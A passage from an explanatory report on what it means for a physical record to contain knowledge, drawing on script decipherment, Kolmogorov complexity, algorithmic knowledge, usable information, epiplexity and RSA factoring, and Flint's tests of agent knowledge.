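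Linear A also has far fewer inscriptions than Linear B, and many are inventories that reveal little about the language. The longest known inscription has about 119 signs and is on an ivory object from Knossos, which the languagehat blog post *Longest Known Linear A Inscription* (2025) describes as probably a scepter. Computers have not removed the need for a related language. The program in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019) compared Linear B with Greek and matched 67.3% of the Linear B words that have Greek relatives to the right Greek word.

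In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, an AI engineer and amateur linguist, claimed to have deciphered Linear A as a Semitic language after using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to search the inscriptions. The main step was to read a sign with no accepted value as "na", which gave a verb in a prayer formula a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". AI Clambake, whose writer knows Di Mino socially, reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. A value chosen because it makes one word Semitic needs a test like the one the tripod tablet provided for Ventris.

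Linear A tablets very probably have intrinsic content, since a scribe who counted more jars would have written a larger number. The unknown language is somewhat like the key to a one-time pad, because the marks mean little without it. But a one-time pad key is used only once, while Cretan scribes used the same language on every tablet, often beside pictures and numerals. With enough tablets, readers could therefore work out the language even without a bilingual text. If too few survive, the content might be impossible for any reader to extract.

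### The rock and the textbook

These cases suggest defining knowledge as a record together with a decoder. Flint considers this definition but objects that a superintelligence might be able to derive an understanding of chemistry by examining an ordinary rock. With the superintelligence as decoder, the rock would yield everything that a chemistry textbook yields to a student, so under this definition it would contain as much knowledge as the textbook. The superintelligence wouldn't need photon imprints from anywhere else, because the rock's own atoms obey the laws of chemistry.

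One response is to specify the reader. The textbook then contains knowledge for us and the rock does not, because we can decode the textbook but not the rock. Flint objects that this seems to give up on objective knowledge, and asks whether there is no objective difference between a painstaking account of a battle and a book of careless stories about it. The objection seems too strong, because whether a given reader could learn the course of the battle from a given book is a matter of fact, and no reader could learn it from the careless book without another source. Still, specifying a reader doesn't explain what makes a textbook readable by so many.

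Flint's best example of the difference is a pair of objects from space. The first is an artifact printed with a theory of spaceship design, made so that any intelligent species could understand it. It begins with pictures that introduce simple concepts, then uses those concepts to explain how to read a more finely printed part. That part explains how to read a still finer one, and so on until the reader reaches the theory. The second object is a recorder that has travelled through space collecting sensor data, from which a sufficiently intelligent mind could derive the same theory.

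The artifact seems to contain knowledge in a way that the recorder doesn't. Unlike the recorder, it includes most of its own decoder. The recorder corresponds to the universe in more detail, since it also has data about particular stars and planets, so detail doesn't explain the difference. Nor does predictive power, because neither object makes predictions by itself, and a sufficiently intelligent finder could use either one to make the same predictions about spaceships. The tripod tablet also has a tiny piece of its own decoder, because the picture shows what the word beside it means. Even the artifact can't supply its whole decoder, since a finder has to recognize the first pictures as pictures.

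### When the decoder supplies the answer

Flint's superintelligence examines the rock, but a program could ignore the rock and print a chemistry textbook stored in its own code. If every program that takes in a region's state and outputs true statements counts as a decoder, then every region contains every fact.

A decoder can also supply part of the answer less obviously than that program does. Raghavendra (2026) demonstrated this in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, using an invented system of emblems. A computer generated 3,000 short inscriptions for a fictional administration, with signs for gods, guilds, ranks and goods. Every inscription has a meaning, but the signs have no sounds, so the inscriptions cannot be in any spoken language. A search program then assigned a letter to each sign, allowing several signs to share a letter, and looked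 for assignments that turned the inscriptions into dictionary words. It found separate keys that made most of the corpus readable as English, as Sanskrit and as Tamil.

The words came from the dictionaries and from the freedom to choose letters. With 419 signs in use and 26 letters to choose from, an English key has about 2,000 bits of freedom, and the average inscription has fewer than five signs to fit. The keys were unstable and did worse on inscriptions that the program had not used to choose them, as we should expect if they were adjusted to the texts rather than discovered.

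A recent reading of the Indus script, from Bronze Age cities in what is now Pakistan and northwest India, has raised the same suspicion. In November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he had used the AI assistant Claude to make nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions readable, and that Tamil fitted them better than Sanskrit or Munda. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), a critic, Harsha Garlapati, ran the same code with Japanese and could "read" a seal in that language too. Since nobody thinks the Indus people wrote Japanese, this suggests that the method can produce readings that the seals don't contain.

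### Choosing the simplest frame

Chris Leong, one of Flint's readers, suggested that we can say what a collection of particles represents only within an interpretive frame, which is roughly what this report calls a decoder. We could then look for the simplest frame under which a system represents certain facts. Leong added that in practice, what a system represents depends on which frames exist in its surroundings, and that one frame can emulate others, as a person does when trying several codes on a message.

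Flint replied with a short version of the artifact example and asked whether there was really no objective difference between the artifact and an ordinary rock from space. A preference for simple frames gives a plausible answer. The artifact's finder can start with a simple frame because the artifact carries the instructions for the complicated part, whereas a frame that reads spaceship designs off a rock seems to have to be much more complex.

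However, a frame's simplicity has to be balanced against what it reveals, because the simplest frame interprets every object as representing nothing. Leong sketched a score that would reward a decoder for the strings it produced, weighted by importance, and penalize it for complexity, but saw that somebody would still have to decide how important each string was. Chloe Thompson avoids this by starting with a particular fact and measuring how much a region helps somebody describe it.

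### Charging for the length of the decoder

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints a string x, and Thompson's measure is the number of bits saved when the program also has the region's state r as input:

K(x) − K(x | r)

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Andrei Kolmogorov's reason for wanting a measure of the information in individual objects. He wrote that probabilities work well for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but that it isn't clear how to apply them to the information in a novel, or in a translation of the novel relative to the original.

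Suppose we divide the sea off the coast into 10,000 squares, and let x be a list with a 1 for each square that has a submerged rock and a 0 for each square that doesn't. If the rocks follow no pattern, no program much shorter than 10,000 bits will print the list. Most lists are like this, because there are 2^10,000 possible lists but fewer than 2^9,990 programs shorter than 9,990 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. We can therefore take K(x) to be 10,000.

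A map r has a cross in every square with a rock. A 200-bit program reads the squares in order and prints a 1 for each cross and a 0 for each blank. If no shorter program works, K(x | r) is 200 and the map's score is

10,000 − 200 = 9,800 bits

Now suppose a pebble replaces the map, and the decoder is a program with the whole list built in. It ignores the pebble and prints the right answer. But it must be at least 10,000 bits long, because that is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The formula subtracts the decoder's length, so with this decoder the pebble scores zero at most. If the pebble has no connection with the rocks, no other decoder does better, and the pebble's score is zero.

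A decoder that stores part of the answer itself grows in proportion to how much it stores. If water has washed out 4,000 squares of the map, a decoder can still give the full list by storing those squares, but this makes it about 4,200 bits long. The table also includes a boat's sonar log, from which a 3,000-bit program can work out where the rocks are.

| Region | Shortest decoder | Score |
|---|---|---|
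| Complete map | 200 bits | 9,800 bits |
| Sonar log | 3,000 bits | 7,000 bits |
| Map with 4,000 squares washed out | 4,200 bits | 5,800 bits |
| Pebble | 10,000 bits | 0 bits |

A sheet coded with a one-time pad would score zero too, because its decoder would need a key as long as the list.

Testing a decipherment on new inscriptions applies much the same principle. If a key has the answers to old texts built into it, those answers don't help decipher new ones. Ventris's 440-bit table, by contrast, continued to work as archaeologists found more tablets.

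The formula can also account for what a reader already knows. If a describes that knowledge, the region adds K(x | a) − K(x | r, a). Someone who has memorized the positions of all the rocks gets nothing from the map, since both terms are close to zero. Likewise, a superintelligence that already knows chemistry gets no chemistry from either the rock or the textbook. This version is closer to extractable content, but it still doesn't count the reader's effort.

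### The choice of programming language

Program lengths depend on the programming language, so someone could cheat by inventing a language with a one-bit command that means "if the input is this pebble, print the list of rocks". The pebble would then score almost 10,000 bits, because the list would be stored in the language instead of the decoder.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. For any two universal languages U and V, meaning languages that can express every possible computation, there is a constant c such that

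|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

This is because we can write an interpreter for V in U. Putting the interpreter in front of any V program gives a U program that is longer by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant depends on the two languages, not on x. The cheat's language doesn't violate the theorem, but an interpreter for it would have to include the 10,000-bit list.

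Grünwald and Vitányi describe complexity as an "intrinsic property" of the object, up to this constant. That is reasonable for very long strings, but the constant can matter for shorter ones. Suppose the interpreter between two ordinary languages takes 5,000 bits in each direction. Thompson's measure subtracts one complexity from another, and each could shift by up to 5,000 bits, so the result could change by up to 10,000. In principle, the map's 9,800 bits could disappear. For a chart of ten million squares, the same change would be at most 0.1%.

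The tablets show what such a constant could consist of. A language with a Greek dictionary and grammar built in would allow very short decoders for Linear B. In a language without them, each decoder would have to include whatever Greek it needed, which might take more bits than all the surviving tablets. Neither choice is clearly correct. People knew Greek for reasons unrelated to the tablets, so building it in isn't a cheat in the way that the stored list of rocks is.

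Also, no program can calculate K(x) for every string. Someone who finds a 200-bit decoder knows that K(x | r) is at most 200, but they generally can't show that a long string has no short description.

### What program length leaves out

Thompson's measure gives credit for lucky matches, but this matters less as the match gets longer. The chance that a randomly marked sheet scores m bits or more about a given fact is at most about 2^−m times a constant that depends on the language. A random mark will show the right bay out of four a quarter of the time, but a random sheet will practically never score 100 bits about the rocks. So if an inscription from outer space matched a long list of facts about Earth, we could be nearly certain that something other than luck connected them. For short facts, luck remains a real possibility, and the measure is unreliable anyway because the score depends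 on the choice of language.

The measure also doesn't account for which facts are worth having. Flint pointed out that a random string has high complexity and suggested that a statement of the fundamental laws of physics would too, then asked why only the laws give power to whoever receives them. But the known laws fit on a few pages, so a long random string probably has far higher complexity, and a sheet of paper would score higher for containing the string than a physics book would for containing the laws. Flint made a similar point about simple representations. Carving the moon's position into a piece of wood every night produces a record that is very easy to read, but the record doesn't contain actionable knowledge in the way that a textbook on Newtonian mechanics does.

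On this measure, the sonar log scores below the map only by the extra length of its program, which doesn't grow with the data. With ten million squares instead of 10,000 and the same two programs, the log would score only 0.03% lower than the map. The measure also excludes the work of finding a decoder. Ventris's table is only about 440 bits long, yet scholars took half a century to find most of it.

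A short program can also take a very long time to run. Suppose a sheet has a 10,000-bit number on it, the product of two secret 5,000-bit primes, and we want the smaller prime. A very short program can find it by trying every possible divisor in turn, but would need up to 2^5,000 steps. Because the program is short, the sheet scores nearly 5,000 bits, about the same as a sheet with the prime itself written on it.

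The rock is a problem again, because a short program could go through possible theories of matter, simplest first, calculate what each implies, and stop at the first that fits the rock's detailed state. If that works, the rock scores about as well as the textbook for the general laws of chemistry. Penalizing length rules out a decoder that stores the answer, but not one that works it out, as Flint's superintelligence does.

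Thompson had doubts about the measure because of this gap between a program's length and its running time. The recorder from space might therefore score as well as the artifact for the theory of spaceship design, even though its finder would have to do much of the research that led to the theory, while the artifact's finder would have to follow a set of lessons.

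## The computation between reading and knowing

Suppose a driver has the kart's hard drive and a map of the same track, both legible and with every symbol explained. The driver could steer by the map at once, but could use the drive only after someone computed the shape of the track from its sensor readings. The reader of Flint's post who distinguished the two senses of "containing knowledge" treated this difference as a separate, quantitative matter.

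This remaining work is the computation needed to get the answer. Suppose the drive stores how fast the kart is turning, 100 times a second, over a 60-second lap. Adding up the readings shows which way the kart was pointing at each moment, so a sustained change reveals a corner. If the corners are evenly spaced, finding the direction of the seventh takes about 4,200 additions. An ordinary processor does them in far less than a thousandth of a second. A person with a pencil, taking two seconds per addition, needs more than two hours, but the kart reaches the corner in 42 seconds. The log is therefore nearly as good as the map for the processor but useless to the person during the lap.

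Another comment on the same post treats the required computation as a delay. Its writer imagines a disk with 10,000 hours of video taken by ships, which a navigator could eventually use to work out the shape of a coastline. The writer proposes that a record contains knowledge for an agent to the extent that the agent can make its behavior depend on the coast by observing the record instead of the coast. Watching the video nonstop takes about 417 days, and until then the navigator's steering can't depend on what it shows. On a 500-day voyage, a map would guide the steering from the first day, but the video only for the last 83. The disk therefore contains some knowledge for the navigator, but less than the map does. The difference shrinks over a longer period, and is small over ten voyages, because a navigator who sketches the coast while watching has a map for every later voyage.

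### A limit on effort

One of Flint's readers proposed including the effort of extracting knowledge in the definition. An observer with no previous exposure to a subject is given access to a region. The knowledge the region contains about that subject is then measured by the number of yes-or-no questions about it that the observer can answer confidently without exceeding a set amount of effort. By this measure, a rock contains little knowledge of human affairs, because reverse-engineering its surface would take far more effort than any reasonable limit allows.

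The reader saw two difficulties. First, a tester can check the answers only with access to the subject, so the method can't measure knowledge of things that nobody else knows. Second, someone who learns that an apple weighs less than 10 kilograms can also answer whether it weighs less than 10.1, less than 10.2 and so on without end. The reader would group such questions into classes. Counting in bits also deals with the second difficulty, because an answer that follows from earlier answers removes no uncertainty.

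Flint welcomed the limit on effort and replied by listing four sources: a chemistry textbook, a set of journal papers from which somebody could work out everything in the textbook, the raw experimental data behind the papers, and the apparatus and materials that produced the data. Flint thinks each source can answer more questions than the one before it but takes more effort to use.

The ranking of the four sources therefore depends on the limit. Suppose that working out how to make a certain molecule takes an hour with the textbook, a month with the papers, two years with the raw data and twenty years with the apparatus. With a limit of one day, an agent can get the answer only from the textbook. With a limit of five years, it can also get the answer from the papers or the data, and the data may rank first because the agent can also use them to answer questions the textbook leaves out. With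 no limit, the apparatus ranks first. A single figure for extractable content hides these changes in ranking. Reporting how many questions an agent can answer from a source at each level of effort would be more informative.

Flint added that the questions also need to be weighted by usefulness. Anyone with the apparatus can easily weigh a particular flask, but a chemist mostly wants to know which series of reactions produces a particular molecule. Flint had no definition of effort or usefulness and asked the reader how to define them.

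The apparatus also differs in kind from the other three. A chemist who runs a new experiment gets the answer from the chemicals, as a crew that sails along the shore gets the harbor's position from the coast. If the question is what a record contains, the ladder should probably stop at the raw data.

### Explicitness as speed of access

Cognitive scientists had debated a version of this problem decades earlier, when they asked which information a mind represents explicitly. On the classical view, information is explicit if a distinct physical symbol encodes it, as a written word does. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), David Kirsh instead proposed a test based on use. Kirsh wrote that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed" (quoted in Pierre Steiner's *Mental Explicitness*, 2005).

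The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3,125" refer to the same number, but most people have to calculate before they can use the phrase. Kirsh considers the phrase a less explicit encoding of 5, and measures how explicit an encoding is by how much computation the reader needs to recover the number. This measure depends on the reader. The phrase is more explicit for someone who has memorized the powers of 5, because they can recall the answer.

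In Steiner's summary, Kirsh counts a symbol as explicit only if a reader can read it in constant time, meaning a time that doesn't grow with the size of the record. A numbered map of the track meets this condition, because looking up the seventh corner takes no longer if the track has a thousand corners. The sensor log doesn't meet it if the program has to add up all the readings from the start of the lap. But if a program adds them up once and stores a running total every second, a later reader can find the kart's direction at any moment by adding at most 99 readings to a stored total.

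Steiner objects that this is a theory of how accessible information is, but the original question was whether it is present. A specialized part of the visual system may carry information in a distinct form, and that information may affect what a person does, even though the rest of the mind can't access it. On the access view, such information would not be explicit. Steiner also thinks the view blurs the difference between information a system could access now and information it is accessing now. On Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents something at a given time if, at that time, it has a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content.

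This objection is persuasive as a point about the word "explicit", but it barely weakens Kirsh's measure if we want to measure extractable content. The two positions are mostly about different questions, as are Flint's judgments about the ship and the kart. *Explicitness with psychological ground* combines them by keeping a structural requirement and treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

### What an agent's algorithm can answer

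Under the view-based definition of knowledge, an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, however hard those consequences are to work out. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) describes and extends a remedy that Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994.

The remedy keeps the old definition and adds a second one. Each agent has a local state, which covers all the information it has, and a knowledge algorithm. The algorithm takes a statement φ and the local state, and always stops with "Yes", "No" or "?". Write s for the actual state of the world, L(s) for the agent's local state there, and A for its algorithm. Then

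Kφ holds at s if φ is true at every state t with L(t) = L(s)

Xφ holds at s if A(φ, L(s)) = "Yes"

Halpern and Pucella call the first implicit knowledge and the second explicit knowledge. The definitions don't connect the two, since an algorithm could return "Yes" to everything. An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows the statement and "No" only when the agent doesn't. An agent with a sound algorithm can explicitly know that the kart turned 90 degrees left at the seventh corner, and that any such turn takes the kart north, without explicitly knowing that the kart then went north.

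The two definitions can give opposite results for an encrypted message. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) considers an eavesdropper who records everything that two people send each other. Suppose Alice encrypts a secret number, 4,821, together with her name and sends the result to Bob. The eavesdropper now has a string that contains 4,821. If no other message could have produced that string, it contains 4,821 in every possibility consistent with her record, so she implicitly knows that she has received the number. If we defined secrecy as the absence of implicit knowledge, encryption could not keep this secret.

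Halpern and Pucella instead define secrecy as a lack of explicit knowledge. In a standard model of an attacker, the algorithm collects the keys she already has, opens every message they unlock, adds any keys it finds inside, and repeats until it finds no new keys. If it has not found 4,821 by then, it returns "?".

A different algorithm could extract more from the same string. Bob's encryption key is public, and in the simple schemes that Halpern and Pucella assume, encrypting the same message always gives the same result. An algorithm that guesses could encrypt "4,821, Alice", compare the result with the recorded string, and return "Yes". It could also find an unknown four-digit number by trying all 10,000, so real protocols use much longer numbers. In another of their examples, someone sends a secret key one bit at a time. An algorithm that checks for this puts the bits together, which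 the standard algorithm doesn't do. In both examples, the eavesdropper's explicit knowledge depends on her algorithm, even though her record and what it implies stay the same.

Some useful algorithms involve chance and are sometimes wrong, so they are not sound. Halpern and Pucella (2005) conclude that a "Yes" from such an algorithm is evidence for a statement but does not by itself make the statement probable. Suppose the ships' video covers 1,000 stretches of coast, exactly one of which has a harbor, and a program classifies each stretch correctly 99% of the time. On average it flags about 11 stretches, and about ten of them have no harbor. A flagged stretch has about a 9% chance of having the harbor, up from 0.1% before the program flagged it.

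Algorithmic knowledge rules out very little. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, review a theorem that for any finite set of statements, some model has an agent who knows exactly those statements. The same holds for three other remedies for logical omniscience, such as listing what the agent knows. What the agent knows therefore depends entirely on the choice of algorithm, and the problem of a decoder with stored answers can recur in a new form. Requiring soundness excludes an algorithm that makes up facts about the coast, but not one with a stored table of the prime factors of large numbers, because factorizations are true in every possibility and so the agent implicitly knows them all.

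### Usable information

A measure in bits can record partial progress, which is lost when an algorithm returns "?". *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines such a measure by limiting which prediction methods a reader may use.

Let R be the state of a region, Y the fact that the reader wants to predict, and V the set of permitted predictors. A predictor f takes the state r and gives a probability to each possible value of Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value. A prediction of 1/2 for what turns out to be the right answer costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor achieves:

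H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](y)

Strictly, this is the limit that the permitted predictors can approach, if none of them reaches it. Write H_V(Y | ∅) for the lowest average loss when the predictors don't receive the region's state. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R)

Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore the region, so usable information is never negative. If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

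For example, suppose three random bits encode the direction of a corner. The corner turns right if the number of 1s is odd and left if it is even, so 100 and 111 mean right while 000 and 101 mean left. Without the bits, either turn is equally likely and the lowest possible loss is 1 bit. An unrestricted reader counts the 1s and predicts the turn with certainty, which reduces the loss to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

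A linear reader may only multiply each bit by a weight and add the results to a constant. It converts the total z into a probability of a right turn with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the weights and the constant are zero, the probability is always 1/2 and the loss is 1 bit. Raising the weight on the first bit affects only the four strings that start with 1. Two of them (100 and 111) mean right and two (101 and 110) mean left, so the effects of a small increase on the average loss cancel out. The same is true of the other bits and the constant. Because the average loss is a convex function of the weights and the constant, if no small change improves it, no large change does either. The linear reader therefore gets 0 bits of information about the turn, even though the string determines it completely.

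Suppose a program counts the 1s and adds a fourth bit, which is 1 if the count is odd. The linear reader can then bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by putting a large enough weight on the new bit. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, though the program used only the first three bits. The data processing inequality rules out such a rise in mutual information. Usable information can rise because the program performs a step that the reader isn't allowed to perform. If the reader could already count the 1s and then apply any of its predictors to the result, the program would add no usable information.

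This removes much of the difficulty that made Flint give up on mutual information. In the earlier example, three unreliable logs of the same track together carried about 8.6 bits, and a map drawn from them by majority vote carried about 8.2. If the kart's controller can consult only one entry per corner, it can't compare the logs, so it gets 5.3 bits from them but all 8.2 from the map. Replacing the logs with the map therefore loses 0.4 bits of mutual information but gives the controller 2.9 more bits of usable information.

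Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a widely used encryption method. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with the message's topic, since unlimited computation can turn either into the other. A program that classifies ordinary text by topic can extract almost no information about the topic from the encrypted version, so decryption increases the usable information. They also see this as a justification for modern machine learning, in which networks turn images into features that a simple classifier can use, even though the features can have no more mutual information with the label than the pixels do.

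Usable information can also depend on direction, whereas mutual information is the same from the track to the log as from the log to the track. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. For a reader limited to fast algorithms, the input of such a function has far more usable information about the output than the output has about the input. This asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the computation and doesn't show which of the two is a record of the other.

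Usable information can exceed mutual information. In the earlier example of the coast with four bays, suppose the harbor is in the first bay with probability 0.7 and in each of the others with probability 0.1. An unrestricted reader starts with 1.36 bits of uncertainty, so an accurate map gives them 1.36 bits. A crude reader can only give all four bays equal odds or be certain of one bay. Without the map, their best choice is equal odds, for a loss of 2 bits. With the map, the loss is zero, so the crude reader gains 2 bits. The extra 0.64 bits come from correcting the reader's poor odds. Usable information therefore measures how much the region improves a given reader's predictions, and a high value may partly reflect how poor those predictions were without it.

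The definition also uses the best predictor in V without counting the work of finding it, just as program length leaves out the work of finding a decoder. Xu and colleagues do show that, for suitable families of predictors, a tester can estimate usable information from samples with a known margin of error. Richer families generally need more samples.

### Learnable structure and apparent randomness

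To calculate usable information, someone has to name the fact of interest. A tester who finds an unlabeled region may not have a fact in mind and may want to know how much there is to learn from the region. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

They consider programs that assign probabilities to possible data and finish within a time limit T. Each program P has a length in bits, |P|, and leaves some bits of the data unpredicted. The best program, P*, minimizes the total:

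|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). The average number of bits P* leaves unpredicted is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every sequence the same probability predicts them as well as any other. A repeating pattern also has little, because a short program predicts all of it. High epiplexity requires regularities that take a long program to describe and that an observer can use within the time limit.

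One of their theorems concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Let k be the length of the seed, n the length of the output, and ε the very small advantage that a fast algorithm may have in telling the two apart. For an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem,

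n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c, and S ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits. The output has an entropy of only 256 bits at most, since the seed determines everything. To the limited observer it looks like almost a million bits of randomness with practically nothing to learn. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers conjecture. If they do, a fixed program can greatly increase the apparent randomness of what it receives.

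Computation can also produce structure that an observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues tested this with one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. They started rows of 64 cells at random, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple, regular behavior, and the measured epiplexity was low. They made no progress on rule 30, so its output was all apparent randomness. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a limited observer can learn from its output.

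Some of the evidence suggests that a textbook would have more epiplexity than a raw sensor log of the same size. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, and found the most epiplexity in the text and the least in the images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels. In a larger estimate based on published training results, text again ranked highest, and video ranked below images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar. Sensor logs also contain noise and near-repetition, which might lower their epiplexity in the same way.

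Epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data, because an observer can find finer patterns in more of it, so 10,000 hours of video could have higher epiplexity than a thin textbook. The measure also doesn't account for subject matter, so a novel might score as high as a chemistry textbook. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task.

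Their chess experiment raises a further doubt. They presented the same games in two formats, either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and with enough computation this format had the higher epiplexity. Models trained on it later did about as well on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead, so they learned more from the harder format. But Flint's artifact from space, with its sequence of lessons, is valuable because it is easy to learn from. A measure that can give a higher score to a harder presentation might rank the artifact below a more difficult version of the same theory.

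More computation can even lower epiplexity. In another test with rule 54, models with limited computation had to learn a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain level of computation, a model that could work through intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because it applied the short rule repeatedly, and the epiplexity fell. Chemistry textbooks may be similar, in that we need most of their rules only because we can't calculate everything from the laws of physics.

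Epiplexity therefore seems to be the wrong tool for ranking Flint's four sources. Usable information ranks them more directly, if Y is the answer to a chemist's question and V contains the predictors that run within the chemist's limit on effort. Epiplexity is more useful when nobody has chosen a question yet.

### Factoring without new information

RSA encryption is a real example of extractable content changing while the record stays the same. An RSA public key includes the product of two secret primes, and anybody who finds the primes can decrypt messages encrypted with that key. Decades ago, the company behind the method published a series of these numbers and challenged people to factor them.

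In February 2020, researchers used the open-source program CADO-NFS to factor an 829-bit challenge number. This took roughly 2,700 core-years, or as much computation as one processor core would do in 2,700 years.

The number had not changed since its publication, and it had determined its factors all along, because a product of two primes has only one factorization. If somebody picks two 415-bit primes at random, their product has more than 400 bits of mutual information with the smaller prime, which is all the initial uncertainty about that prime. A reader with the right software and enough processors can use all of those bits, while a reader who can't factor numbers of that size can use almost none.

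Anybody can now copy the published factors, but they would be getting them from the announcement, not from the product. The software has a wider effect because it also works on other numbers of similar size. Suppose an eavesdropper recorded messages protected by an 829-bit key, and years later got the software and enough processors to run it. The extractable content of the recordings would increase for her, even though the recordings had not changed. In Halpern and Pucella's terms, she would have the same local state and a better algorithm. The software would make little difference to someone with only a laptop.

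### Does every measure need a chosen observer?

Each of these measures depends on the choice of a limit on effort, a knowledge algorithm, a set of predictors or a time limit, and that choice determines whether the encrypted message contains its secret or nothing. Flint wanted a definition that somebody could apply to a sealed container without first deciding where the agents are, and might object that these measures assume an agent from the start.

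Xu and colleagues accept the dependence and call it "a feature instead of a bug", because the assumptions in their definition are explicit. They also point out that mutual information results from choosing a reader with unlimited computing power. On this view, intrinsic content is a special case of extractable content. Using mutual information for Flint's container therefore doesn't avoid choosing a reader, because it assumes one that no physical container could hold. Still, the unlimited reader is unique, since there is only one set of all possible predictors but there are countless smaller sets.

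One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to use a broad class of observers. *Computational relative entropy* (Meyer, Raza and colleagues, 2026) does this for quantum systems. Suppose an observer receives many copies of one of two states and has to say which it is. The chance of mistaking the second state for the first can shrink exponentially with the number of copies, and the relative entropy is the best possible rate. Entropy and mutual information both follow from it. Meyer and colleagues limit the observer to a polynomial number of copies and elementary operations (gates), and ignore differences that shrink faster than any polynomial. They define a computational entropy that gives the best rate at which such an observer can compress data.

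Their definition doesn't mention any particular person or machine, so two researchers who accept it can't disagree about who the observer is. But they still have to choose which computations the observer can run. A large quantum computer could factor RSA products in polynomial time, so an observer with quantum gates could read messages that, as far as anyone knows, an observer limited to ordinary polynomial-time programs can't. The observer's task matters too. Meyer and colleagues describe older definitions of computational entropy, some based on compressing data and others on telling distributions apart, and researchers have shown that these can give different values.

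A polynomial limit also doesn't determine what can be computed from a single region of fixed size, because it concerns how the work grows as problems get larger. It stayed the same when researchers factored the 829-bit number. For the kart or the robot vacuum cleaner, a limit in seconds and operations is more useful. The vacuum cleaner's owner could take V to be everything that the machine's own processor and memory could compute from its videos overnight. That set is definite, even if it is hard to search, and it depends on the hardware rather than on what the machine reports about itself. It would change if the machine had a faster processor or could send its videos to a larger computer.

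## Knowledge measured by what an agent can do with it

A navigator who can reach a map, decode it and do the arithmetic may still steer without it. Some accounts of knowledge therefore start with an agent's behavior and trace it back to the record. In Flint's version, the sunken map does not count as knowledge because nobody used it. Other accounts measure knowledge by what an agent could do with a record, or by whether the agent would survive as well without the information.

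### Moving an agent without warning

To run Flint's test, we put an agent in one environment and let it adapt. We then suddenly move it to another environment, which Flint calls kidnapping it, and compare its performance there with that of an identical agent that was there from the start. We repeat this for many environments similar to the original. If e is the original environment and e′ is a new one, the score is

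average over e′ of (performance of an agent that started in e′ − performance of an agent moved from e to e′)

The more consistently the moved agent does worse, the more knowledge it had accumulated about e.

For the karts, Flint imagines freezing the world just as a kart enters a right turn and swapping the turn for a left one. Suppose the planning kart normally takes a left turn in 4 seconds. After the swap, it needs several camera images to notice the change, and by then it has partly committed to turning right. It takes 7 seconds, losing 3 because of what it had learned. The bumping kart takes 9 seconds either way, with or without a data recorder, so it scores zero. The planning kart is still faster than the bumping one after the swap, so a high score isn't a sign of bad driving.

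Someone could build a kart that expects tracks to change shape and recovers quickly when they do. Flint says the test would still detect this kart's knowledge, as long as the kart acts on a model that takes time to build. However, it would score lower than the ordinary planning kart even if its model of the track were just as good, because the score also depends on how fast an agent can correct a wrong model.

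General knowledge is a bigger problem. Suppose a kart spends its first laps learning how hard it can brake before its tires slip. On another track with the same surface, it will do better than an identical kart that starts there, so its score is negative. To detect what it learned, we would have to move it to a different surface, but there is no equivalent environment for a chemist's knowledge of chemistry.

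Damage can also look like knowledge on this test. If the first track bends a kart's steering rod, the kart will do worse on every other track than an undamaged kart that starts on that track. We could rule this out by checking that the kart has improved on the first track.

### Why learning increases the cost of error

Flint finds it counterintuitive that an agent becomes more sensitive to its environment as it learns. In one example, a computer scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. Suppose the satellite could be in any of 100 positions, and the computer starts with a 90% chance of reaching it in each of them, given enough time to search. After many observations, the computer settles on position 37. If we moved the satellite just before the transmission, the message would miss. The computer's chance of success is now close to 100% for position 37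 and zero for the other 99, so its average over all positions has dropped from 90% to about 1%.

In another of Flint's examples, someone from an isolated community that bans technology learns to use a search engine. This person can now find food, housing and health care in many more situations. But they do worse in any world where search engines give false answers, and far more physical configurations of a search engine give false answers than true ones.

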